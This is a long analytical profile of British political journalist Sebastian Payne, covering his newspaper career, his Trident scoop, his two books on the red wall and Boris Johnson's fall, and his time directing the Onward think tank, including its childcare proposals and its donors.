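# Sebastian Payne: political journalist, author and director of Onward

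## Journalism before Onward, 2011 to 2022

Sebastian Payne is a British political journalist and a columnist at The Times. He spent almost seven years at the Financial Times, a London business daily, where his last job was reporting on Whitehall, the departments and officials of the UK central government. He wrote two books on the Conservative Party under Boris Johnson, prime minister from 2019 to 2022. He directed Onward, a centre-right think tank, for about two years.

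The jobs came in this order:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Data reporter, The Daily Telegraph |
| 2012–2015 | Online editor, then deputy editor of the Coffee House blog, The Spectator (with a 2014 fellowship at The Washington Post) |
| January 2016–December 2022 | Financial Times: digital comment editor, political leader writer, Whitehall correspondent, Whitehall editor |
| December 2022–late 2024 | Director of Onward |
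| From the end of 2024 | Writer and columnist, The Times |

### A computer scientist in political journalism

Payne grew up in Gateshead, in the north-east of England. He took a degree in computer science at Durham University in 2010 and a master's in investigative journalism at City University London in 2011. Soon after he moved to Onward, Parker interviewed him for a Durham student readership in *Profile Sebastian Payne* and asked for his advice to budding writers. Payne answered that anyone trying to get into national journalism needs a "USP", a unique selling point. He said his own was that computer science had made him "good with data and maths", so he could adapt in ways that others couldn't.

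The Daily Telegraph hired Payne in 2011 as a data reporter, someone who looks for stories in figures, and his computer science degree would have been an obvious advantage. He also had experience in journalism. At Durham he had run Purple Radio, the student station, for a year, overseeing twelve hours of programmes a day, and had edited music coverage for the student newspaper, Palatinate. He had also done an internship on The Guardian's media desk. Many people enter journalism with only student experience and a specialist master's, so his computer science degree probably explains why he started in data reporting better than it explains why he got a job in journalism at all.

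In 2012 Payne moved to The Spectator, a conservative weekly magazine, as online editor, and later became deputy editor of Coffee House, its politics blog. He names Fraser Nelson, then the magazine's editor, as one of the most helpful people he worked with, and repeats Nelson's advice that writing is a muscle that needs regular exercise. In 2014 The Washington Post gave him its Laurence Stern fellowship, which put him on the paper's national desk for nine months. He returned to The Spectator afterwards, although Ahmed (2022), in *Payne departs the FT for think tank Onward*, lists the Post among his earlier employers as if it were a separate stage of his career.

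### Four jobs at the Financial Times

The FT hired Payne as digital comment editor, not as a political reporter. On 29 October 2015 The Guardian reported, in *FT hires Spectator's Sebastian Payne as digital comment editor*, that from January he would oversee a redesign of opinion coverage on FT.com, with more video and audio, and write for both the website and the printed paper.

This mattered commercially because newspapers increasingly saw opinion writing as a way to win and keep subscribers, and more than two-thirds of the FT's 746,000 subscribers were paying for a digital package. That March, the FT had replaced its metered system, which let people read a limited number of articles before paying, with cut-price trials. In July its owner, Pearson, had agreed to sell the paper to the Japanese group Nikkei for £844m. Lionel Barber, the editor, called Payne "one of the most talented digital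 innovators of his generation". The wording suggests Barber thought he was hiring someone who understood the web, though editors often praise new hires in such terms.

Payne then became the paper's political leader writer. Leader writers write a newspaper's unsigned editorials, which state the paper's view rather than their own. An FT editorial on Brexit from those years is therefore poor evidence of Payne's opinions, even if he drafted it, and outsiders usually can't tell which editorials he drafted.

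Payne returned to signed reporting in March 2019 as Whitehall correspondent, when Theresa May's government was repeatedly failing to get its Brexit deal through the House of Commons. Nobody knew whether the government would fall or whether May would get a deal. He remembers the period as "proper parliamentary drama", with a government propped up from one day to the next, and told Parker he doubted there would ever be another time like it for reporting.

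Payne was promoted from Whitehall correspondent to Whitehall editor at some point between the summer of 2020 and October 2021. The Financial Times' *Introducing Payne's Politics*, a summer 2020 notice about its podcast, still lists him as "correspondent". Battle of Ideas' *Sebastian Payne*, a speaker's biography for a London debate on 10 October 2021, lists him as "editor".

"Editor" here means a senior reporter with a subject, as it often does on British newspapers. Payne specialised in the Conservatives and levelling up, the Johnson government's name for narrowing economic gaps between regions of the UK. He also wrote a fortnightly column for the opinion pages on politics outside Westminster. When Lucy Fisher of Times Radio replaced him, the FT wanted her to examine what lay behind the day's political news, especially on the Conservatives and foreign policy, according to InPublishing's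 *Financial Times appoints Lucy Fisher*.

The FT's weekly UK politics podcast, which predated Payne, became *Payne's Politics* on 4 July 2020. In it he discussed the week's events with the paper's correspondents and outside commentators. According to the publisher's blurb for Payne's *The Fall of Boris Johnson*, the podcast was shortlisted for News Podcast of the Year at the 2020 National Press Awards. After he left, the paper relaunched it as *Political Fix*, with Fisher as a co-host.

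### The plans for Trident

When asked to name his best story, Payne chose one outside the levelling-up beat, about secret plans to relocate Trident if Scotland became independent. He said the story took months.

Trident, the UK's nuclear deterrent, is a submarine-launched missile system. The submarines operate from Faslane, on the west coast of Scotland, and a depot at nearby Coulport stores and maintains key parts of the system. This arrangement depends on Scotland staying in the UK, or at least on a Scottish government willing to host it. In the summer of 2021, neither looked guaranteed. The Scottish National Party (SNP), which opposes nuclear weapons, had won re-election in May on a promise of a second independence referendum. In August it made a power-sharing deal with the Scottish Greens, and together they held 72 of the 129 seats in the Scottish Parliament.

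The FT published the story on Wednesday 1 September 2021, a date that follows from City A.M.'s *UK could be forced to move nuclear weapons abroad if Scottish independence bid succeeds* and from a news agency report in the Daily Sabah (2021) the next day. It attributed the plans to several senior officials who had received briefings on them. The options, as El Nacional, a Catalan news site with its own interest in independence referendums, summarised them, were these:

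- Move the submarines to the Royal Navy base at Devonport, in Plymouth. This was the preferred option.
- Move them to an ally's base. The candidates were Kings Bay in the US state of Georgia and Île Longue in Brittany, where France keeps its own missile submarines.
- Leave them where they are, on a long lease from the new Scottish state. Faslane and Coulport would become a British Overseas Territory inside an independent Scotland, a "Nuclear Gibraltar".

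None of the three options is easy. City A.M. cited a 2014 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that relocation within the British Isles could cost up to £4bn. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, noted that experts expected adapting another site to take years. This partly explains why officials would consider the lease despite its difficulties, since it is the only option that doesn't require another site for the submarines.

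The Ministry of Defence appeared to deny the story. A spokesman told reporters that "there are no plans to move the nuclear deterrent" from the Clyde, in a statement that STV News' *Nuclear subs 'could be moved abroad' if Scotland votes Yes to independence* carried in full. The ministry also tweeted that, contrary to a recent press report, the deterrent and the jobs it supports were staying in Scotland. The New Statesman, a left-leaning political weekly, pointed out that the tweet did not materially deny the story's contents. The spokesman's statement came closer to a denial, but the FT had reported on what officials would do if Scotland left, and the statement did not rule out a contingency plan. Neither response addressed Devonport, the foreign bases or the lease.

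So the denial doesn't count for much against the story. The anonymous sourcing is a bigger weakness, because an outsider can't check what the officials had heard or how far the planning had gone. "Preferred option" could describe a detailed plan or just a line in a briefing paper.

The Scottish Government repeated that it wanted the "safe and complete withdrawal of Trident from Scotland". The New Statesman thought that ministers would be irresponsible not to prepare for independence, but that leaks of this kind could help either side. Repeated stories about cost and disruption might put voters off independence, or they might make it seem inevitable.

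### Pay in the red wall

Payne's regular subject, levelling up, began as a slogan. In *Post-pandemic economic growth*, a UK parliamentary committee recalled that Johnson used it on becoming prime minister in July 2019, when he promised to answer "the plea of the forgotten people and the left behind towns". Lee (2024), in *Why don't we level up?*, traces the idea's prominence to the 2019 election campaign, when Johnson saw that the Conservatives could win seats in the North by promising them investment. These seats were part of the red wall, a group of seats in the North, the Midlands and Wales that Labour had long held. The Conservatives won many of them that December.

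On 7 September 2020 the FT reported Onward's finding that earnings in the seats the Conservatives gained in 2019 were on average 5% lower than in the seats Labour still held. The figure comes from Onward's *Measuring up for levelling up*, published that day as the launch document of a new taskforce of Conservative MPs. Onward also found that, in the lowest-paid quarter of constituencies in Great Britain, the Conservatives, a party people associated with the prosperous South, now held 77 seats and Labour 74.

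Both numbers need careful interpretation. The 5% relies on an average across all Labour seats, which in 2020 included much of London, where pay is high. That average is a poor guide to pay in Labour seats in, for example, the North-East. *Painting the town blue*, a report by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, put typical weekly pay in the newly Conservative parts of the old red wall at £449, which was £39 below the level in Labour seats across the country. Within the North, the Midlands and Wales, however, pay was £9 a week lower in Labour seats than in the newly Conservative ones. The Conservatives had therefore won places that were poor by national standards, but no poorer than nearby Labour seats. The two think tanks grouped the seats differently, so their pay gaps aren't directly comparable.

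The count of 77 against 74 avoids the London problem, since a few very well-paid constituencies can't change which ones fall in the bottom quarter. But it ignores how many seats each party held. The Conservatives won more than 360 seats in the 2019 election and Labour about 200, so roughly one Conservative seat in five was a low-pay seat, against more than one in three for Labour. The Conservatives did have more low-pay seats, which gave their MPs a real reason to care about wages there, but low pay had not become more typical of Conservative seats than of Labour ones.

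Onward wanted the government to publish a geographical breakdown of every budget and to set itself three tests. Earnings in the worst-paid areas should grow faster than they recently had, unemployment in the areas where it was highest should converge with the national average, and so should employment in the areas where it was lowest. Whether regional inequality had been getting worse was disputed. Onward calculated that London's economy had been the same size as the North's in 2004 and was now a quarter bigger. BBC News' *Conservative MPs launch 'levelling up' taskforce* contrasted this with a report in which the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economics research institute, argued that regional inequalities in earnings and household incomes had fallen since the early 2000s. Both can be right, because Onward measured output and the Institute measured earnings and household incomes. Onward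 accepted that different indicators can give quite different results.

There were so many measures to choose from that a government could easily promise levelling up without settling what it meant. On 3 May 2021, Payne and his FT colleague Chris Giles reported that confusion over the plan had prompted Johnson to hire a new adviser. The UK Government presented the change more calmly, saying that levelling up remained core to its vision. It announced that Neil O'Brien, a Conservative MP, would be Levelling Up Adviser, that a new unit shared by Downing Street and the Cabinet Office would drive the work, and that a white paper (a formal statement of policy) would follow. These steps came nearly two years after the slogan was first used, which tends to support the FT's account.

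While he was still a reporter, Payne also used Onward's phrase "Workington Man" in an FT article about Workington, a Cumbrian town. Onward had coined the phrase for the typical first-time Conservative voter of 2019, and it noted Payne's use of it in *Workington looks to Boris Johnson to level up the town*. The BBC covered Onward's research too, and a journalist on this beat could hardly have avoided it, so his use of the phrase is not very significant. But Payne told Parker that Onward's focus on levelling up was one of the things that drew him to the think tank.

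## Two books on the Conservatives under Boris Johnson

Payne wrote about the red wall at much greater length in his first book, *Broken Heartlands: A Journey Through Labour's Lost England*, which Pan Macmillan published in September 2021. For it, he travelled through ten constituencies to work out why Labour had lost places like these. His second book, *The Fall of Boris Johnson: The Full Story*, published in November 2022, covers the last months of Johnson's premiership.

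### Ten constituencies

*Broken Heartlands* opens in Gateshead, with Payne's background and the people he grew up with. From there he went to Blyth Valley, in Northumberland, and on through Yorkshire, the Lincolnshire coast and the Midlands to Burnley, in Lancashire. He did many of the interviews outdoors because of the pandemic. He joked to Parker that the book amounted to ten ways of saying he had sat on a cold park bench, two metres from someone explaining why their town needed help.

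The table lists the ten seats with their 2019 results. Boundaries changed before the July 2024 general election, so the last column gives the main seat or seats that replaced each one, all of which Labour won.

| Seat in the book | 2019 winner (majority) | Main successor in 2024, won by Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Blyth Valley | Conservative (712) | Blyth and Ashington; Cramlington and Killingworth |
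| North West Durham | Conservative (1,144) | Blaydon and Consett; Bishop Auckland |
| Sedgefield | Conservative (4,513) | Newton Aycliffe and Spennymoor |
| Wakefield | Conservative (3,358) | Wakefield and Rothwell |
| Don Valley | Conservative (3,630) | Doncaster East and the Isle of Axholme |
| Great Grimsby | Conservative (7,331) | Great Grimsby and Cleethorpes |
| North East Derbyshire | Conservative (12,876) | North East Derbyshire |
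| Coventry North West | Labour (208) | Coventry North West |
| Heywood and Middleton | Conservative (663) | Heywood and Middleton North |
| Burnley | Conservative (1,352) | Burnley |

In *Broken Heartlands*, a largely favourable review for the magazine Lobster, Booth describes the ten seats as Conservative gains from Labour in 2019. Eight were, but North East Derbyshire had already gone Conservative in 2017, and Labour narrowly held Coventry North West. Payne could describe what the lost seats had in common, but he had only one seat that Labour kept to compare them with, which limits what his journey can show.

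He interviewed residents, business owners, new Conservative MPs and some of the Labour MPs they had beaten. He also interviewed Johnson, Tony Blair, Peter Mandelson, Nigel Farage and Keir Starmer, Labour's leader at the time. According to The Week, he spoke to every living Labour leader except Jeremy Corbyn, who had led the party to its 2019 defeat. The omission is awkward because Payne identifies Corbyn as one of the causes of that defeat. The historian Rohan McWilliam, who is otherwise warm about the book in *Sebastian Payne, Broken Heartlands*, calls the omission a weakness and notes that Payne talks to politicians and civic leaders more often than to voters.

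### Why Labour lost them

The standard explanation of the 2019 result is Brexit plus Corbyn. Payne accepts that both mattered, but thinks they finished off something much older. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pits, shipyards and steelworks closed, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. The secure jobs went, and so did the clubs and the close communities that had formed around them.
2. Labour governed from 1997 to 2010 without replacing what had gone. David Blunkett, a former home secretary, told Payne that the party had transformed people's prospects but hadn't understood that they needed a new model of security and community. Austerity after 2010 then cut public services, and some voters blamed their Labour councils.
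3. New businesses and new private housing arrived, so many of these places became better off. Young people still left for university and jobs in the cities, which made the remaining electorate older and more favourable to Brexit.
4. The 2016 referendum set Labour's voters against its MPs. Payne cites an estimate by the political scientist Chris Hanretty that 70% of Labour constituencies voted to leave the European Union, while only 5% of Labour MPs had supported leaving.
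5. In 2019 Corbyn put voters off. Johnson attracted them with optimism, a promise to finish Brexit and a break with austerity.

Payne later told Parker, more briefly, that the "umbilical cord" between working-class England and Labour "had been pulled and Brexit snapped it". Deindustrialisation made the seats winnable, and Brexit, Corbyn and Johnson explain why they fell in 2019 and not a decade earlier.

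The claim about prosperity is the least familiar part. Payne objects to calling these areas "left behind". Around Blyth he saw new detached houses that dwarfed the miners' terraces, and few cars more than five years old. McWilliam concludes that Corbyn's slogan, "the many, not the few", failed partly because it didn't describe the relative prosperity voters were experiencing.

This is in some tension with the rest of the argument, since Payne also met people grieving for the communities they had lost. Both can be true, because one constituency can contain ex-miners and commuters on new estates, and a person can be better off and still miss the old clubs. But the theory is hard to test, because almost any town will fit if both hardship and prosperity can explain a Conservative vote.

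### North West Durham

North West Durham, Payne's second stop, shows how the causes combine. It was a large, mostly rural seat with a history of mining and manufacturing, and Labour had held it since 1950. The steelworks at Consett, its main town, closed in 1980. In *How the Red Wall Turned Blue*, Chakelian, the New Statesman's Britain editor, praises Payne for noticing that Consett then regenerated. Developers built new estates, and the population grew larger than it had been in the town's manufacturing prime. Chakelian had seen the same change on a visit before the 2019 election, when the new houses were popular with commuters to Newcastle and Durham.

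Laura Pidcock, a close ally of Corbyn, was the seat's Labour MP from 2017, and Payne calls the constituency a "Petri dish" of Corbyn's project. A former Labour voter there told him that Johnson "seems straightforward" and didn't have the word "no" in his vocabulary.

Pidcock won by 8,792 votes in 2017. Two years later Richard Holden, the Conservative candidate, won by 1,144. Labour's vote fell by about 6,500, while the Conservative vote rose by only about 3,500. The Brexit Party, which had not existed in 2017, took about 3,200. The result looks more like Labour losing its voters' loyalty than a mass conversion to Johnson.

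### What the critics said

Chakelian liked the book because Payne looks beyond flat-cap stereotypes and lazy myths, writes sensitively about deindustrialisation, and finds weaknesses in Johnson's offer to his new voters. Johnson admitted to Payne that people in Downing Street kept telling him "nobody understands" what levelling up means. But she thought Payne didn't settle whether 2019 was a blip or the start of a long-term shift.

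Grace Blakeley, a socialist writer, was much more critical in *Labour Politics and Working-Class England* (Catalyst, 2022). She agrees with Payne that Labour's decline was long, and gives a good reason: Corbyn and Brexit were both live issues in 2017, when Labour did well, so their presence alone can't explain Labour's defeat in 2019. Her main complaint is that he hardly speaks to any workers. At the iPort, a logistics park, he interviewed the founder but none of the staff, though he noted their zero-hours contracts and long shifts. In North West Durham he let the owner of Lanchester Wines, who was annoyed that his workers were unionising, blame Labour's decline on its closeness to the unions.

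Blakeley has her own stake in how people remember Corbyn, but McWilliam noticed the same imbalance in a friendly review, so it is probably real. The imbalance matters most for the claims about motive. Caroline Flint, for example, a defeated Labour MP, told Payne that her London colleagues hadn't listened on Europe and immigration. She may well be right about what her constituents thought, but she also has an obvious interest in that explanation.

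Blakeley also objects that Payne skipped Preston, where a Labour council had used the spending of local public bodies to create jobs and keep money in the area. Leaving it out is understandable because Labour hadn't lost the seat, but Preston would have given the journey a useful comparison it lacked, with somewhere in the north where Labour stayed popular.

Pan Macmillan's page for *Broken Heartlands* lists it as The Times's political book of the year and as a book of the year in the Telegraph, the Guardian, the Daily Mail and Payne's own paper, the FT. It was not on the shortlist that The Bookseller printed for the 2021 Parliamentary Book Awards.

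### What happened to the seats

Parts of the book soon became out of date. At the end of the first edition, Payne wrote of Johnson, "Barring a catastrophe, he is the favourite to win again." Phipps (2022), in *The loss of the red wall*, points out that in the updated edition, a year later, Payne was describing a prime minister clinging to office. Labour had meanwhile regained Wakefield in a June 2022 by-election, after a court convicted the seat's Conservative MP of sexually assaulting a child. Phipps also found the book one-sided because it included plenty of senior figures from Labour's Blairite wing but, at national level, only John McDonnell, Corbyn's shadow chancellor, from the other side.

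Early in 2023 Parker asked Payne whether the red wall would swing back to Labour. Payne thought that some "very good" new Conservative MPs, including Holden, had a good chance of holding on, though a lot would depend on the national picture. Of the nine Conservatives who had won these seats in 2019, only Holden was still in the Commons after the July 2024 election. The boundary review had abolished his seat, North West Durham, so he stood in Basildon and Billericay, in Essex, and won by 20 votes. Consett's voters therefore couldn't vote for or against Holden, but they did elect a Labour MP.

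The 2024 results count most heavily against the idea that economic change had made these places durably Conservative. The party lost votes there even though the new estates remained. Payne had expected Sedgefield, Blair's old seat and by then a fairly prosperous one, to be among the hardest for Labour to win back, but Labour won its main successor at the first attempt. The Conservatives had also won four of the nine seats by fewer than 1,400 votes in 2019, so a small swing was enough to reverse those results.

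The claim that the old tie between these voters and Labour had broken has held up better. Labour's share of the national vote rose by less than two points between 2019 and 2024, to about 34%. Labour won mainly because the Conservative vote collapsed, partly towards Reform UK, the successor to the Brexit Party. In North East Derbyshire, the Conservatives and Reform together won comfortably more votes than Labour.

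Later voting supports this. In April 2025 Hilhorst (2025), in *How the Labour heartlands lost their faith in politics*, reported that voters in former mining constituencies distrusted all politicians, not only Labour ones, and that Reform stood to benefit. Days later Reform won 65 of the 98 seats on Durham County Council, which covers both Consett and Sedgefield, and took control of councils in Doncaster, Derbyshire and Lancashire. Local elections are an imperfect guide to general elections, but voters who leave Labour, return and leave again within six years aren't behaving like lifelong supporters of any party. Payne was right that these voters had lost their loyalty to Labour, but he too readily assumed that they had transferred it to the Conservatives.

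### How Payne reported Johnson's fall

Johnson announced his resignation on 7 July 2022, after a spate of resignations from his own party (Hetzner, 2022, *Boris Johnson steps down following a series of scandals*). On 25 July, The Bookseller reported that Pan Macmillan had bought the inside story from Payne, for publication by Christmas. The book went on sale on 24 November, twenty weeks after the last events it covers. Payne called it a "first draft of history".

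In *A startling account*, the former Conservative MP Keith Simpson says that the publishers persuaded Payne to write the book, and that he drew on 40 hours of interviews with cabinet ministers, senior civil servants, MPs and Johnson's confidants. Payne asked each of them whether the premiership was bound to end in resignation.

Payne thinks Johnson's fall was inevitable, because Johnson never accepted that he had to face the consequences other people face. The immediate causes were the "three Ps": Paterson, partygate and Pincher. Payne was asking about inevitability a few weeks after the event, and most of the people he asked had just watched it happen, so the answer was likely to be yes.

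The narrative starts in November 2021 at the Garrick Club, a private members' club in London, where Johnson joined a reunion of former Telegraph journalists. Owen Paterson, a Conservative MP, was facing suspension for lobbying on behalf of companies that paid him. Johnson backed a plan to rewrite the disciplinary process. The plan angered MPs on both sides, and he soon had to drop it. Payne suggests that guests at the Garrick discussed how to save Paterson. Charles Moore, Johnson's former editor at the Telegraph, denies taking part in such a discussion, as UKPOL's *BOOK REVIEW : The Fall of Boris Johnson* notes.

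Partygate was the scandal over gatherings in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns. Johnson told parliament there had been no parties. In January 2022 the civil servant Sue Gray found "failures of leadership", and Johnson's allies organised to save him under the name Operation Big Dog. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February gave him a chance to recover some standing, until the police fined him. In June he survived a confidence vote of Conservative MPs by 211 to 148, with about two in five voting against him. Payne writes that Johnson spent hours that day signing letters to MPs with a fountain pen while the printer jammed.

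The third P was Chris Pincher, the deputy chief whip, who faced allegations of sexual misconduct. Johnson falsely denied having known about Pincher's reputation. On 5 July the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, and the health secretary, Sajid Javid, resigned.

### The last full day

Payne spends about forty pages on Johnson's final two days. An extract published in the FT, and also carried by the NZ Herald, follows 6 July almost hour by hour. In the morning Michael Gove, the levelling-up secretary, privately advised Johnson to go. Johnson answered that "they're going to have to prise me out of here". He then faced Prime Minister's Questions and a two-hour committee hearing while ministers continued to resign.

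At about 6.15pm Graham Brady, who chaired the committee of backbench Conservative MPs, told Johnson that he would almost certainly face another confidence vote the following week, and lose. Cabinet ministers had been waiting upstairs for hours, and his aides sent them in one at a time. That evening Johnson sacked Gove by phone. By 10pm 43 members of the government had resigned, and his team couldn't find enough people to replace them. Johnson gave up after hearing one of the names proposed, saying it wasn't fair to give the country "a D-list government".

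The resignations, the questions in the Commons and the committee hearing were public at the time. Payne adds an account of who privately told Johnson to go, in what order, and what he said back. Most of this comes from people he doesn't name, such as "one aide", "one insider" or "one senior official", and its reliability varies a lot from scene to scene.

Payne prints Johnson's morning conversation with Gove as dialogue, but attributes part of it to "those briefed on what happened". By Payne's account, Gove promised to tell no one about the meeting and Johnson told only a handful of people. The exact words are therefore second-hand at best, unless one of the two men was a source. The sacking has more support, because Tim Shipman of The Sunday Times had already reported Johnson's line to Gove, "No Mikey mate, I'm afraid you are", though both journalists may have got it from the same person.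 An official who was there described the tea going cold while ministers waited in silence, which is the sort of detail a witness would remember.

Payne's most important claim, which is also among the hardest to check, is that officials had quietly prepared for the possibility that Johnson would ask the Queen for a general election to save himself. Under the Lascelles Principles, a convention dating from a 1950 letter to The Times, a monarch may refuse if three conditions hold: parliament can still do its job, an election would damage the economy, and someone else could govern with a majority. Payne thinks all three held. But an open refusal would have caused a constitutional crisis, so the head of the civil service, the Queen's private secretary and Brady stayed in private contact to stop the request from reaching her. One senior official told Payne that Downing Street would have been told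 that the Queen "couldn't come to the phone".

Payne says that this guidance was informal and never tested. Several of his sources describe what people would have done or expected, which is weaker evidence than an account of something that happened. It is easy to believe that officials worried about an election request, but much less clear whether the three men had a settled plan.

### Reviews and an award

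Tim Stanley, in *The three Ps that brought down Boris*, enjoyed the book and compared it to a comic novel. Stanley, who wrote that he had voted more for Johnson than for the Conservatives in 2019, thought the Ukraine chapter the most revealing because it shows Johnson being decisive and knowing his subject. He quibbled that a book about the last few months leaves out the qualities that had taken Johnson to the top. Simpson also recommended it, but thought it came too soon to be "the full story".

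The political scientist Mark Garnett found useful quotations but little analysis in Payne's account of Johnson's fall. In *Chronicles of Tory Chaos*, Garnett disputes its starting point. Payne describes Johnson as at the top of his game in November 2021, but only a quarter of the public then thought he was up to being prime minister. Garnett also argues that the mass departure of junior ministers, rather than the cabinet, brought Johnson down.

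Payne's own reporting partly supports Garnett's view of the cabinet. Payne writes that the ministers who went in to see Johnson "made the decisive difference", but Johnson left those meetings and started planning a reshuffle. One cabinet minister told Payne that seeing Johnson as a group would have ended things by 6pm. Johnson finally stopped because he had too few people left to appoint.

In February 2023 the book won Best Political Book by a Non-Parliamentarian (Booksellers Association, *Parliamentary Book Awards Winners Announced*, 2023). Booksellers choose the shortlists and parliamentarians vote for the winners, so some of the voters had probably lived through the events in the book.

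Payne told Parker that, on balance, he preferred *Broken Heartlands*, which he called "the book that is from my heart". The Johnson book was closer to conventional political journalism, with a timeline to follow. Payne thought the story of *Broken Heartlands* would matter more in 20 years, and that many more people would write books about Johnson.

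## Director of Onward, then columnist at The Times

Payne next became director of Onward, a think tank that has explicitly aligned itself with the Conservatives since Will Tanner, Martyn Rose and Neil O'Brien founded it in 2018. Think tanks research public policy and try to persuade governments and parties to adopt their proposals. Many of the best-known British ones are charities, which the law bars from supporting a party, but Onward is a not-for-profit company without charitable status.

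Tanner had worked for Theresa May, Rose was a businessman, and O'Brien was a Conservative MP who later advised Johnson on levelling up. Michael Gove, then environment secretary, spoke at the launch. DeSmog, a website that investigates fossil-fuel lobbying, reported in *Influential Conservative Think Tank's Funders Include BP, Shell and Equinor* (2023) that five members of the founding advisory board had taken roles in Conservative cabinets by October 2023.

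When Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, Tanner, whom Payne succeeded as director of Onward, became his deputy chief of staff, leading on policy. Other former Onward staff also became government advisers. According to DeSmog's *BP and Shell Funded Group Was Sunak Government’s Most Popular Think Tank* (2024), only Policy Exchange, a right-wing think tank where Sunak had once worked, supplied more.

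Ahmed reported the appointment on 7 December 2022, the day Payne announced it. A few months into the job, Payne told Parker he liked it because he enjoyed running something, wanted Onward to "win some big arguments" and, as someone from the North-East, was drawn to levelling up. An election was due by January 2025, and he wanted to concentrate on what Onward could get done before Westminster "gets into election mode".

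Payne continued to work as a commentator. In February 2023 he discussed Brexit, Johnson and the next election with Krishnan Guru-Murthy on a Channel 4 News podcast, *The Conservative party is the Brexit party* (2023), whose title quotes him. But he now also had policies to promote, starting with childcare.

### Childcare

Payne inherited this campaign, since Onward's *First Steps* (2022) came out on 2 December, five days before he announced his new job. Onward published it with Siobhan Baillie, a Conservative MP who had sat on its advisory board, according to *Onward First Steps* by NDNA, the nurseries' trade association.

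The report argued that British childcare was too expensive and that state subsidies for it were confusing. Three departments ran at least eight schemes to help parents pay. Childcare took 26% of parents' joint income, against an average of 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A nursery place for a child under two, at 25 hours a week, cost £140, about twice what an average household spent on food. The UK also spent six times more public money on three-to-five-year-olds than on children under three, while France and the Netherlands spent similar amounts on each group.

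Onward polled 1,037 parents of children under five. Of those not in work, 65% agreed that the demands of childcare were the main reason. That figure is probably too high, because Onward asked parents whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree. Asking them to choose from a list of possible reasons would have been a better test. Onward also found that 30% of parents said costs had made them or their partner consider leaving work, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people who consider leaving may not do so.

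Onward assumed that the Treasury had no more money to give, so it tried to rearrange what was already there. Its main proposals were these:

- Create a single system of childcare credits for children aged one to four, which the state would pay monthly and in advance, with an extra credit for low-income families.
- Let parents take more of their Child Benefit early. They could draw up to a third of the whole entitlement in the child's first three years and accept smaller payments later.
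- Replace separate maternity and paternity leave with 12 months that parents could divide as they liked.
- Pay childminding agencies £1,000 for each new childminder they registered who started trading. The number of childminders had halved in ten years.

The Child Benefit idea is the neatest of these because it costs the state almost nothing over a childhood. If payments last 16 years, a family would normally receive about 19% of the total in the first three. Raising that to a third would increase the early payments by nearly 80% and cut the later ones by about 18%. The risk is that a family spends the money early and then misses it when the child is ten.

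The government acted within months but mostly took a different approach. In the Budget of 15 March 2023, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised working parents in England 30 hours of free childcare a week in term time from when a child was nine months old, where the existing 30-hour offer began at age three. The change took effect in stages between April 2024 and September 2025, at a cost of more than £4bn a year by 2027–28.

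Hunt also raised the monthly limit on how much parents on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could claim back for childcare. It rose by 47%, from £646 to £951 for one child and from £1,108 to £1,630 for two or more, according to *Leave them kids alone!*, Marlow and Risino's briefing for the free-market Adam Smith Institute.

Some of this resembles what Onward had asked for. The new free hours went to the under-threes, whom Onward had said the system neglected. Parents on Universal Credit who were starting work could get help with childcare costs up front, and new childminders got a bonus of £600, or £1,200 if they joined through an agency. But Hunt enlarged the free-hours scheme, whereas Onward had wanted a simpler system of credits, and he found billions that Onward had assumed weren't available. He also let nursery staff in England look after five two-year-olds each, up from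 four. Looser staffing ratios were the only reform in Onward's poll that more parents opposed than supported, by 52% to 27%.

Payne told Parker that Onward had "started a debate in government" about getting mothers back to work. Even that may overstate its role, because Labour, employers and parents' groups were all pressing for cheaper childcare at the time. With Tanner in Downing Street, Onward's work would certainly have reached the people making the decision. It may have persuaded them, at most, that the problem deserved money, since they did not adopt most of Onward's plan.

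### Levelling up and the Towns Unit

Onward's work on levelling up also predated Payne. In March 2020 it argued that too much public spending on infrastructure, science and culture went to regions that were already rich. Later that year it calculated that 35% of people in the UK lived in areas where average income was at least 10% below the national average, compared with 12% in Germany. Payne had covered that research for the FT before he became Onward's director.

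By then the policy had shrunk to the £1.1bn Long-Term Plan for Towns, which Sunak announced in October 2023. It gave 55 towns £20m each over ten years to spend on high streets, safety and transport. In January 2024 he made Adam Hawksbee, Payne's deputy at Onward, interim chair of a new Towns Unit that would help deliver the plan and speak up for towns across government.

The post was part-time, and Hawksbee kept his job at Onward. The right-wing political gossip site Guido Fawkes, which called Onward "wet" (an old insult for moderate Conservatives), saw Tanner's influence in the appointment. That is a reasonable guess, but the site offered no other evidence, and Hawksbee's work on regional policy also made him a plausible choice.

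The appointment is the clearest example of Onward getting close to government under Payne, because one of its senior people was now helping to run a policy. It is more doubtful that the policy could do what Onward wanted. In 2020 Onward had asked ministers to judge themselves by earnings, unemployment and employment in the weakest areas. For a town of 60,000 people, £20m over ten years comes to about £33 per resident a year. That might revive part of a high street, but it seems unlikely to raise local wages much.

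Sunak's government extended its plan to 75 towns in March 2024, and a year later the Labour government relaunched it as the Plan for Neighbourhoods, with up to £20m for each of 75 places. Hawksbee left Onward in 2024.

### Donors and access

All this work depended on donors, who drew the sharpest published criticism of Onward during Payne's time there. In October 2023 the journalist Peter Geoghegan examined its list of funders in *Guess who bankrolls the leading Tory think tank advocating for coal?*, published in the newsletter Democracy for Sale and republished by DeSmog. The list had more than 20 corporate partners. Shell and BP belonged to Onward's "business network", whose members paid £12,000 a year plus VAT for briefings, networking and early sight of reports. Equinor, the Norwegian company developing the Rosebank oil field in the North Sea, also donated.

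Geoghegan also found prices for Onward's events at that autumn's party conferences. A company could pay £30,000 to sponsor a drinks reception for around 200 MPs, advisers, journalists and business leaders, with a speech from a senior cabinet minister and remarks from the sponsor. At the Labour conference, £17,500 would pay for a private roundtable led by a senior MP or shadow minister.

Carla Denyer, then co-leader of the Green Party, called it "a huge concern" that fossil fuel companies were funding a think tank with so much influence over both government and opposition. Seven months later she told DeSmog that Onward looked like "a fossil fuel dinosaur in new clothing". DeSmog had checked every department's records for 2023 and found 17 ministerial meetings with Onward, more than with any other think tank. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank close to Sunak's predecessor,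 Liz Truss, had nine.

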